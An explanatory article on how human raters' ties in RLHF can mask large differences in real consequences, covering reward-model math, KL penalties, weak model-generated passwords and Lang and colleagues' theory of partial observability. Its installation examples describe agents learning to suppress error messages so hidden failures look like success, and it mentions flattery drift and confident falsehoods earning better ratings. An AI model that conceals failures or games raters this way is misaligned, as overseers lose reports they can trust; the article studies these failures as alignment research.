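# When human raters see no difference between AI outputs but the consequences differ

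## The argument, its terms and one example

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, in stages. In the first and longest, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Later stages shape what the model does with that ability. In one of them, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people known as raters compare the model's outputs and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they liked. A second model can take the rater's place.

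Raters judge outputs by what they can see. Two outputs that look equally good to them often are, but sometimes they differ in effects that arrive later or fall on other people. Training will still make the model more likely to produce one of the two. If the ratings don't determine which, a factor that nobody chose may do so, and the outcome may matter a great deal.

### From comparisons to a trained model

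Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on pairs of one- to two-second video clips. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, and the experiments required between half an hour and five hours of human time. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the same procedure for language models in three steps.

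The developer first collects comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater marks the preferred one. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million of these for the family of language models described in *Llama 2* (2023). The developer then trains a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Raters therefore see only a small sample of what the model writes, and the reward model scores the rest. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, a deduction from the score that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, which is the model before training on ratings.

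Fitting the reward model takes a rule that connects scores to choices. The most common one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is still the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A on a given prompt, and d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)]

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. A gap of 2 gives A an 88% chance of winning the comparison, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 0 gives it 50%. No other gap gives 50%, so a fifty-fifty preference in this model means that the two scores are equal.

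Fitting minimises a loss, which for each pair is −μ log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A). Here μ is the share of the preference that goes to A, which is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and ½ for a tie. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap d is P(A preferred to B) − μ. When the rater chose A, the slope is negative at every gap, so training keeps increasing the gap. When the rater marked a tie, the slope is zero at d = 0, positive above it and negative below, so training pulls the two scores together, whichever is higher.

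The reward model therefore does learn something from a tie, namely that the two outputs deserve the same score. Writing about tests in which a program supplied the comparisons, Christiano and colleagues note that ties carry significant information as long as they are not too common. But a tie doesn't indicate which of the two outputs the language model should produce.

### What a tie can mean

Two options are in a *rating tie* when a rater judges them equally good at the time of rating. They are in a *consequence tie* when their real effects are equally good, whatever any rater thinks. A *hidden difference* is a difference in real effects between two options in a rating tie.

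In an *inversion*, unlike a tie, raters prefer the option with the worse effects. Casper and colleagues give the familiar example of language models trained on ratings, which can sound confident when they are wrong and can get better ratings as a result. More ratings of this kind make things worse because they steer training towards the worse option, whereas a tie doesn't steer it either way. An experiment in which raters favour a confident falsehood shows that people can misjudge outputs, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent between outputs whose effects differ, which is the evidence an argument from ties needs.

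A rater who calls two outputs equal may be in any of four situations.

The effects may really be equal. If a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, a model can answer "red" or "green" and nobody is worse off. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes 102 prompts of this sort to check whether a reward model avoids strong or arbitrary preferences among equally correct answers.

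A difference can also be too small for the rater to notice. Raters for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for studying this kind of training, saw some pairs that differed only in punctuation and were instructed to call one output "slightly better" anyway. About 18% of all preferences were slight ones, and in the main experiments the researchers treated them like any other preference.

The difference can also be hidden because it lies outside what the rater is looking at, and this is the case that worries people. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked so much like grasping on screen that the raters could not tell the difference. This condition is called partial observability, meaning that the rater sees only part of what the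 system did or brought about.

Finally, the options may be too different to rank. To someone with a headache, "take an aspirin" is the more helpful answer and "see a doctor" the more cautious one. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish such conflicts between principles from indifference, where no principle favours either answer. They had GPT-4o judge the pairs of answers in two safety datasets against 21 principles and found conflicts in 15 to 20% of them. A rater may still firmly prefer one answer despite a conflict, so a conflict leads to a tie only when the rater cannot resolve it.

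Suppose a developer gives raters one button for "equally good" and a rater presses it in all four situations. The records would look like this, with invented numbers for the real effects.

| Situation | Real effects of A | Real effects of B | Stored label (μ) | Score gap that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects equal | 10 | 10 | ½ | 0 |
| Difference too small to notice | 10 | 10.1 | ½ | 0 |
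| Difference hidden | 10 | −500 | ½ | 0 |
| Too unlike to rank | no common scale | no common scale | ½ | 0 |

Nothing in the last two columns would let an engineer find the third row.

Actual datasets handle ties in several ways, and few keep more information than this. Christiano and colleagues came closest to doing so. Their raters could answer "equally good", which was stored as ½, or say that they were unable to compare the clips, in which case the pair was left out of the data. This separates the fourth situation from the others, but only by discarding it. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, also turned ties into 50% labels. Meta's raters for *Llama 2* had to pick a winner and could then grade their choice "negligibly better / unsure", a single label that covers both raters who see almost no difference and raters who cannot decide.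 On those pairs, Meta's reward models matched the raters' choices 52 to 55% of the time, little better than chance. On the clearest pairs, the safety model reached 94% on safety data and the helpfulness model reached 81% on helpfulness data.

Most datasets don't let raters record a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that a rater who would have called a tie then picks at random, which over many pairs again amounts to a fifty-fifty label. They show that these forced choices shrink the measured gaps between outputs that do differ, and they recommend an older extension of Bradley–Terry with a parameter θ, at least 1, for how readily raters call ties. Two outputs with equal scores then tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). The extension makes better use of ties, but its formula for the probability of a tie stays the same when A and B are swapped.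 Developers can use it to learn that two scores are close, but no statistical treatment of a symmetric record can show them which output to prefer.

Raters who disagree can also produce a pooled fifty-fifty split, but this is not a rating tie because each rater has a preference. Excluding slight preferences, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters preferred opposite outputs in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters six grades of preference and no option for a tie, then averaged the three scores that agreed most closely and rounded the result. Every "A = B" in their data therefore comes from raters who mildly disagreed. They published those pairs but did not train their reward models on them.

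A follow-up question could identify the fourth situation, in which the rater cannot rank the pair. Suppose the developer slightly improves one of the two outputs, say by fixing a clumsy sentence, and asks again. A rater who found the pair equal will now choose the improved version, while one who could not rank the pair will probably still hesitate. The question cannot identify the third situation, because a rater who is unaware of a hidden difference will also choose the improved version. Somebody has to find out about the consequences to tell a hidden difference from true equality.

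### The argument

With these terms the argument takes five steps.

1. Raters judge some pairs of outputs equally good.
2. In some of those pairs, the real effects differ by a large amount.
3. Inside a rating tie, the feedback gives no direction.
4. The trained model still produces one of the two outputs more often, so something other than the feedback on that pair decides.
5. Factors that nobody chose can therefore decide matters of importance.

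It is hard to deny that human raters sometimes see no difference between two outputs, but how often this happens is uncertain. Liu and colleagues could not test their method on human ties because so few datasets record any. Instead, they used models as raters, as well as a set of ten reward models whose average gap between the two responses' scores was close to zero for a large share of pairs in a well-known dataset. In one such pair, the responses to a question about the themes of *Oliver Twist* were a list of interpretations and a rambling paragraph on homelessness. The average gap was 0.0, but that result is about reward models, and the original rater had picked the list.

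Step 3 follows from the formula, but only for the label on the tied pair itself. A reward model learns from all its pairs at once, so what it learns from the others, perhaps a tendency to favour longer answers, can affect its scores on this one. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls such inferences useful but underdetermined outside the coverage of the data. A reward model also returns a number with many decimal places, so two different outputs will hardly ever get the same score. The tests in *RewardBench 2* provide indirect evidence of how reward models handle ties. Malik and colleagues scored the models on whether they ranked every right answer above every wrong one and whether the spread among right answers stayed smaller than the margin over the wrong ones. The leading models got between 67 and 91 out of 100. A model can lose points by failing either test, so the scores do not measure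 arbitrary preference alone, but they show that reward models do not automatically handle ties well.

The *tie-break* is whatever makes the trained model favour one of two equally rated options. Step 5 follows from step 4 only with the further premise that the tie-break is often something nobody chose. A developer who foresees a tie can write a rule for it. If nobody foresees it, the tie-break may be a *training artifact*, a feature of the model that comes from accidents of data, random seed or method. Scale then gives the accident more effect than one person's whim would have. Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, whose discretion builds up case by case and leaves time for review, whereas a deployed model can repeat the same discretionary choice across millions of interactions at once.

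The conclusion is only that this can happen. How often it does depends on step 2, which is an empirical claim and the easiest of the five steps to challenge. One objection to step 2 is that large hidden differences are rare, so most ties are harmless. Another reply is that even when these differences occur, they don't matter for long, because developers can correct them once the effects come to light.

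### Passwords

Password generation is a good example because the relevant difference can be measured. For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the security firm Irregular sent Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" fifty times, each time in a fresh conversation. The fifty answers contained 30 distinct passwords, and one sixteen-character password appeared 18 times.

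Each string looks fine by itself, with uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols in no evident order. Irregular tested the first one it received with several strength checkers, including the one in KeePass, a popular password manager. They estimated about 100 bits of entropy and rated the password excellent, and another checker, zxcvbn, estimated that cracking it would take "centuries". Entropy here measures how many guesses an attacker needs. Each extra bit doubles that number, so 20 bits means about a million guesses and 100 bits means a 31-digit number of guesses.

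Irregular then estimated the passwords' entropy from how each model behaved. With 70 characters to choose from, a truly random string has 6.13 bits per character, or about 98 bits for sixteen characters. More than half of Claude's passwords began with a capital G, so the first character had only about 2.08 bits, and all positions together had about 27. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, Irregular could see the probabilities of the most likely characters as the model wrote a password. At one position, the probability of a 2 was 99.7%. A twenty-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, compared with more than 120 for a random one.

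The entropy estimate for Claude is, if anything, too high, because adding up the positions treats them as independent. Where one character makes the next more likely, the true entropy is lower than the sum. An attacker who knew the most common string and tried it first would have been right in 18 of the 50 runs.

A checker can be this far off because it assesses a single string, and the weakness comes from how the string was generated. If a proper random generator had produced the same sixteen characters, as it could have, they would have been a good password. They are a bad one because the same model may give them to the next person who asks, which can't be detected by inspecting a single output.

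Suppose a rater compares a password from the model with a truly random string of the same length. Both look random, and a password checker would rate both at around 100 bits. Even a careful rater with such a tool has no reason to prefer either, so the two are in a rating tie. But the random string is about 71 bits stronger, so guessing it would take an attacker more than a billion trillion times as much work.

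Coding agents can create a password by running a program that draws random characters or by writing a string themselves, and the result looks plausible to the user either way. Irregular found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically ran the program when using Opus 4.6 if the request was "Please generate a password", but tended to write the string itself if the request was "Please suggest a password". Few users would expect this difference in wording to affect the security of a database.

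So far this is an interpretation. Irregular's study does not deal with raters, and nobody has shown that raters ever compared passwords in the training of these models. Irregular attributes the pattern to next-token prediction, which teaches a language model to produce likely text, whereas a password should be unlikely text. If so, pretraining could have produced the pattern before any rating took place. Sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most likely continuation, also affects the results. The fifty runs used a temperature of 0.7, which a coding agent had picked without the researchers noticing at first. At 0, the most common string came up in all ten runs. At 1.0, the maximum for Claude, it still came up in two of ten, and Irregular saw no significant change in the overall pattern.

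The password case strongly supports step 2, because it shows two outputs that look equally good but differ enormously in effect. It only illustrates the later steps. We don't know whether raters saw any passwords. If they didn't, the models got no feedback on them, which left the models without direction, just as a tie would have. If they did, their ratings could hardly have corrected the pattern. Comparing one model's passwords before and after training on ratings would be a start on finding out which happened.

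Other models show the same pattern. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, repeated the test in 2026 with 40 models and 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, the lowest share of any model. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, though their passwords shared many fragments, and one Llama model put the same six characters into 96% of its passwords. GitGuardian then searched 34 million passwords that had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed about 28,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, as generated by language models and concluded that the problem is not widespread.

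## How consequences drop out of a rating

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes a folder named "old". The folder might contain duplicates, or it might contain the only backup of a firm's accounts, which nobody will miss until a disk fails. In either case, the agent reports that it has freed 40 gigabytes, and a rater scores that report.

The difference between the two versions can be lost at several points before it reaches the training data. The disk hasn't failed yet when the rater reads the report, so unless the developer waits for the outcome or simulates it, the rater can at best predict the harm. The report is also the same in both versions, so even a very careful rater can't tell from it which version produced it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users were already in this position when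 the model began to read web pages that the users didn't see. Users could still give the answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback.

The rater then fills in what the record leaves out. A rater who believes that agents check for backups will assume copies exist, while one who has lost files before may not. Either way, the rater has to give a single score, and someone who thinks the result is certainly fine can give the same score as someone who thinks it is probably excellent but possibly a disaster.

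Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer rating questions without holding an opinion. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent ratings leaned in particular directions, so pooling more raters would not produce an even split. Nobody can check afterwards what a rater had in mind, because the available datasets typically contain only the prompt, the responses and a label for the preferred one (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026).

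### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of the path from a history to a rating. A history s is everything that happened, and G(s) is its true value. The rater sees only a log o and holds a belief B(s | o), the probability that history s lies behind that log. The rater then values the log at the average over the histories it might have come from:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

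When the rater compares two logs, the Bradley–Terry formula applies with V in place of the score and an added constant for how consistently the rater picks the log they value more. Two logs with the same V are equally likely to be picked, which is a rating tie. Histories that leave the same log therefore always tie. Different logs tie if their averages match. For example, if one log could only have come from a history worth 5, and the other leaves the rater thinking that a worthless history is four times as likely as one worth 25, both logs average 5.

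The rater in the model averages correctly and never changes their mind, an assumption that Lang and colleagues describe as optimistic and false in practice. They are also generous in assuming that the learner, the algorithm meant to infer G from the feedback, has unlimited comparisons and an exact description of the rater's beliefs.

Even this learner can fail in a very small case. Suppose one log fits two histories, A with belief 0.8 and B with belief 0.2, and the rater values that log at 5. Another log fits only history C, which is worth 10. The learner then has only one equation, 0.8 × G(A) + 0.2 × G(B) = 5, for the two unknowns G(A) and G(B).

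| G(A) | G(B) | Value of the shared log | Better of A and B | Best of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | neither | C |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | A | C |
| 0 | 25 | 5 | B | B |

All three rows fit the ratings perfectly, however many comparisons the developer collects. Yet B is the best thing the system could do if the last row is true and the worst if the middle row is true.

The theorem generalises this. The beliefs form a matrix B with a row for each log and a column for each history. Its kernel, ker B, is the set of all changes to the histories' values that leave every log's average unchanged. In the small case, ker B includes adding 1 to the value of history A and subtracting 4 from the value of history B, as well as any multiple of that change.

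Some of these changes may be impossible because the values of different histories depend on each other. In the model, a history's value is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through, with a possible discount for later ones. Γ is the operation that adds up the rewards, and its image, im Γ, is the set of all value functions that some choice of rewards could produce. Lang and colleagues prove that a value function G̃ in this set leads to exactly the same choices as the true G if and only if

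G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ and c is a constant.

The constant is harmless because it raises the value of every history equally. The *ambiguity* is the intersection ker B ∩ im Γ, and the value functions that fit the feedback are called *feedback-compatible*. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can identify the true value function among them.

The possible error is larger when the rater considers one of the histories very unlikely. If the rater's beliefs in histories A and B are 0.8 and 0.2, lowering A's value by one point offsets raising B's by four. With beliefs of 0.999 and 0.001, it offsets raising B's by 999, so B can be disastrous or very good with hardly any effect on the rating. A history that doesn't occur to the rater has a belief of 0, so its value has no effect at all. For example, if a rater looks at one password and never considers that the model may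 give it to other people too, the consequences of that don't affect the rating.

### An installation with identical logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with an instruction that discards error messages. The rater reads the log. The values below come from the paper, with its penalty for hiding a failure set to 1.

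| After the drivers | What the log contains | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs normally | Drivers succeeded, CUDA succeeded | 11 |
| CUDA installs with errors suppressed | Drivers succeeded, CUDA succeeded | 11 |
| The agent stops | Drivers succeeded | 1 |
| CUDA fails with errors suppressed | Drivers succeeded | −5 |
| CUDA fails normally | Drivers succeeded, CUDA error | −4 |

A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The user doesn't care which happened, so this is a consequence tie, but the learner can't determine that. It can infer only that the two values average 11 when weighted by the rater's beliefs. If the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent installed CUDA normally, then values of 6 for a normal success and 31 for a success with errors suppressed fit just as well as 11 and 11.

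These wrong values would change what the agent does. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. Under the true values, a normal attempt is worth 3.5 on average and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3, so the agent should install normally. Under the wrong values, the averages are 1 and 13. An agent trained on the wrong values would suppress errors every time, leaving the user worse off whenever an installation failed.

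An agent that stops after the drivers leaves the same log as one that tries to install CUDA, fails and discards the error. Their outcomes in the table differ by 6 points, but a rater can't see this from the logs.

### When feedback rewards appearances

With the values in the same table, the rater can also prefer the worse outcome. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. If the rater considers these equally likely, the log is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 to them, while a log with a CUDA error is worth −4. The rater therefore prefers the log of the hidden failure to that of the open one, although the hidden failure is worse. With the penalty at 1, this feedback steers the agent towards concealment unless the rater's suspicion of a hidden failure exceeds five in six.

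A naive learner, such as standard RLHF, treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it ends up maximising how good histories look to the rater. Lang and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong, both defined by comparison with the truly best policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes raters overestimate it more and so gets better ratings. In *overjustification*, it makes raters underestimate it less but actually performs worse. Lang and colleagues prove that if each history always produces the same log, and naive training settles on a policy that isn't truly best while rejecting one that is, then the chosen policy must show at least one of these failures. The result extends to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

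In the paper's example of overjustification, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can prove that it did the work by turning on detailed logging, which the user would rather not read. If the rater distrusts short logs, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging anyway.

Neither failure would occur if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. Such a rater could estimate the agent's average performance without reading any logs, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

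Although a tie is different from an inversion, ratings that tie two outcomes can lead training to favour the worse of two actions. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, while trying to install CUDA with errors suppressed is worth −3.4 on average, so the agent ought to stop. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, so it gets the same rating, and the occasional success gets a much higher one. Naive training will therefore favour the hidden attempt over stopping, however suspicious the rater is.

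### A learner that knows what the rater can see

A developer who understood the rater's blind spots could try to correct for them. Lang and colleagues tested this on their two installation tasks. They computed a simulated rater's choices for all 28 pairs of different histories, fitted a reward for each state, and worked out the best policy under those rewards. They compared a naive learner, which took the choices at face value, with one that was given an exact model of what the rater could see and believe.

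| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a quiet log | Naive learner | Learner that knows the rater's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Installs normally | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Skips NumPy | Installs with default logging (best) |
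| NumPy | 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Installs with detailed logging | Installs with default logging (best) |

The naive learner never found the best policy, while the learner that knew the rater's view found it in three of the four cases. That count slightly overstates how well the method works. In the two NumPy cases, the feedback is sufficient according to the theory, and the method found the best policy in both. In the two CUDA cases, the theory predicts that some ambiguity remains. The method found the best policy in only one of them, which the researchers attribute to luck. All ten training runs in each case ended in the same policy, so whatever resolved the ambiguity in the CUDA cases did so consistently within each case.

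This is a proof of concept with a simulated rater and a few states. Nobody has a table of a real rater's beliefs, and those beliefs may differ between raters.

Using the rater's view can even do harm when ambiguity remains. In the small case with histories A, B and C, suppose that A and B are both truly worth 5. A naive learner gives each of them the value of the log, 5, and correctly aims for C. A learner that uses the 0.8 and 0.2 can fit the same feedback with other values, and if it settles on 0 for A and 25 for B, it will aim for B. Lang and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such a learner needs either a good way to choose among the values that fit the feedback or a cautious way to act when it can't choose.

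### When the ambiguity disappears

If every history produces a different log and the rater reads it correctly, the ratings determine all values up to the constant. This demands a lot of the rater, but Lang and colleagues also found weaker conditions that are enough.

Unreliable logs, for example, don't have to be a problem. Suppose there are two histories, each of which produces its own log two-thirds of the time and the other's log one-third of the time. A rater who starts out thinking both histories equally likely will give a probability of 2/3 to the one that matches the log they see. If the histories are worth −1 and 2, the logs are worth 0 and 1 to the rater, who will choose the second 73% of the time. Because the logs' values are two different averages of the histories' values, a learning algorithm that is given the rater's beliefs can recover the true gap of 3. It doesn't need a record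 of which log the rater saw. A rating tie between these two logs would mean that the histories were equally good.

The general version of this condition is that the logs are noisy copies of the histories, that the noise is mathematically reversible, and that the rater updates correctly from a starting belief that excludes no history. Reversibility requires more than each history having a different pattern of logs. With three histories, the noise is irreversible if one history's pattern is exactly halfway between those of the other two, even though someone who saw enough logs from the same history could tell which of the three it was.

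Reversing the noise also gets harder as the logs become less informative. If each log pointed to the right history only 51% of the time, the rater's gap would be one-fiftieth of the true one. A learner that assumed 52% would infer half the true gap. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred values, but the bound on those errors depends on how close the belief matrix is to being non-invertible.

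Noise of this kind can't help when two histories always produce the same log. The kernel then contains something other than zero, and only limits on which value functions are possible can remove the ambiguity. They do so in the NumPy example. Installing NumPy quietly and skipping it leave the same log, but skipping it consists of steps that also occur in histories with other logs, so the learner can add up its value from those. That gives the learner one of the two values behind the shared log, and it can solve for the other, just as knowing that A is worth 6 would establish that B is worth 1. This fails with CUDA because the two kinds of success occur only in histories with the log they share.

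Timing can also provide the missing equation. In another of the paper's examples, two states look identical to the rater, but the system tends to stay in them for different lengths of time. The rater therefore judges the odds of each state differently after a short wait for the next informative observation than after a long one, which gives the learner two equations for two unknowns.

Feedback on other pairs can therefore reveal which of two tied options is better if the learner knows what the rater believed and that values add up in a known way. A standard reward model doesn't have information about what the rater believed, and for most of what language models do, nobody has established that values add up in a known way.

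### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and colleagues' model assumes that raters hold probabilities over complete histories of a complicated system, which they acknowledged people don't do. They suggested that raters instead form expectations about a few features that matter to them. Lang and Forré developed this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). In their model, the rater has a sense of how strongly each feature is present, and the ambiguity consists of the differences in true value that the ratings can't reveal. They call a belief model *complete* when any change in what people care about that leaves all the ratings the same also leaves the true value of every history the same.

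One example is a vulnerability in code that the rater fails to detect. Suppose that working code adds 10 to an output's value and a security hole subtracts 500. If raters never notice security holes, the ratings don't depend on the 500, and the learner could put any number in its place. If raters notice the obvious holes but miss the subtle ones, the learner can infer from the obvious ones how much people dislike security holes and apply this to the subtle ones. This works only if the learner can recognise the subtle holes itself and knows that the raters missed them, and if people mind both kinds equally.

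Whether any ambiguity remains depends only on the belief model, not on what people value, so in principle a developer could check for it before collecting any ratings. But the belief model is hard to get. Lang and Forré relax the requirement with *belief model covering*, where the learner doesn't need to know the rater's true beliefs exactly and instead uses a model flexible enough to include them. Their preliminary proposal is to adapt a large pretrained model so that its internal representations mimic those beliefs.

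Raters also have beliefs about what happens after the record ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. A car trained on that preference may go off the cliff if it learns to drive only decently.

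In a simplified version, the rater compares a safe action with a risky one that can end in a win or a loss, and sees only the first step of each. The risky action is better if the agent will win more often than it loses. Whatever the agent's real skill, a rater who expects exactly even odds will call the two a tie, and a slight change in the rater's confidence will break it. In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that simple interventions to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities also changed their preferences significantly. Their synthetic experiments showed that it is often a mistake for raters to assume that the agent will act optimally. The human study is evidence for this account's central assumption that beliefs affect ratings, but it concerns shifts in preference, not how often people see no difference.

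### Differences too small to notice

Even when a difference is in the record, it can be too small for the rater to notice, and such differences can add up.

Theories of preference usually assume that someone who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, should be indifferent between x and z. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) drops this assumption because people can't discriminate perfectly between levels of value. In Luce's example, quoted in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010), someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups, running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between any cup and its neighbour, so a chain of 400 ties connects the first cup to the last, even though they prefer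 the first.

Luce called an ordering of this kind a *semiorder*. For a finite set of options, it amounts to a simple rule with a threshold δ, the largest difference that the person still overlooks:

x is preferred to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

Here u is the value of an option to that person. If δ is a quarter of a cube, the first cup ties with the next 25 and beats all the others.

The Bradley–Terry model has no threshold. If raters compared only neighbouring cups and called every pair a tie, the best fit would give all 401 cups the same score, from one cube to five. Adding a single comparison between the first cup and the last easily repairs this, because the best fit then spreads a gap of about 5.6 evenly along the chain. Neighbours differ by only 0.014, which still predicts an almost even split, but the model now gives the one-cube cup a better than 99% chance of beating the five-cube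 cup.

Small visible differences are therefore a much milder problem than hidden ones, because a developer can find them by comparing options that are further apart. Comparing identical logs cannot distinguish a hidden failure from an agent that stopped.

A developer might test each new version of a chatbot only against the previous one, never against a much earlier one. If each version flatters users slightly more than the last, raters could call a tie every time, even if they would have rejected the eventual chatbot at the start. How far the chatbot drifts depends on how the developer chooses between tied versions, since small changes in random directions would largely cancel out.

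## How training chooses among options rated equal

A short calculation shows that ideal training with a KL penalty keeps the odds between two tied outputs the same as in the reference model. Real training departs from this ideal, so other factors, such as raters' taste in wording and the random seed, can also break ties.

### What a KL penalty does with a tie

Take a single prompt. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model writes output y, π(y) for the probability after training, and r(y) for the score. The developer also picks a number β, which sets how heavily the penalty counts against the score. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

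Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where Σ means adding up over all possible outputs. The left-hand sum is the average score. The right-hand sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the trained model matches the reference model.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and a constant λ enforces this. At the maximum, the slope with respect to each π(y) is zero:

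r(y) − β (log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials gives the best policy, where a policy is a set of output probabilities and ∝ means "proportional to":

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing the result for A by the result for B removes the constant:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

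If A and B have equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the odds of A against B stay the same as in the reference model. Moving probability from one to the other would increase the penalty without raising the score.

Two outputs with equal scores therefore keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model writes B a thousand times less often than A, so will the trained model, however much raters like both. The same holds for whole groups of outputs that share a score, such as all the careful ways of doing a task and all the careless ones. Direct preference optimization has the same optimum. Its loss on a pair labeled fifty-fifty is lowest when the pair's odds match those of the reference model, so training on recorded ties preserves those odds.

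Suppose the agent from the earlier example, asked to free disk space, has three options. It can delete the folder "old" immediately (A), look for other copies before deleting it (B), or free no space (C). The reports for A and B are identical, so both score 1, and C scores 0. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | A: deletes at once | B: checks, then deletes | C: frees no space | Odds of A to B |
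|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| Best policy with a KL penalty, β = 0.31 | 74% | 25% | 1% | 3 to 1 |
| Training on the score alone, stopped when C reaches 1% | 90% | 9% | 1% | about 10 to 1 |

The last row shows what can happen without the penalty. Any split between A and B earns the same score, so the objective doesn't determine the split, but training still produces one. In the simplest version of training, each output has an adjustable number, and every step changes that number in proportion to the output's current probability times its score minus the average score. A and B exceed the average by the same amount, but A is more probable, so its number rises more. A's lead over B grows as long as C has any probability, and if training continued forever, B's probability would approach zero.

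*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to maximising average reward. On this account, a KL penalty only counteracts the pressure towards collapse, and developers have to tune it carefully.

The penalty seems to work better on some tasks than on others. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes training a small open model on problems with several correct solutions and measuring the diversity of its correct solutions. On the PantryPlan task, diversity was 0.91 before training and 0.931 after training with β at 0.3, much as the formula would suggest. On MathIR, a mathematical task, the model trained with the same β solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses correct solutions found during training. A developer who cares about correctness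 may therefore have good reason to weaken the penalty, and then the reference odds no longer hold.

### Raters' taste for typical text

The calculation so far takes the scores as given. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that scores are biased towards familiar, predictable wording, which people find easier to process. They tested this on HelpSteer, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. Its raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score. They then compared the helpfulness scores with each response's probability under a pretrained model, which they used as a measure of how typical the text is.

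Leaving out a noise term, their model of the score is

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If raters had no such bias, α would be zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated it at 0.57 using one pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 using another, GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

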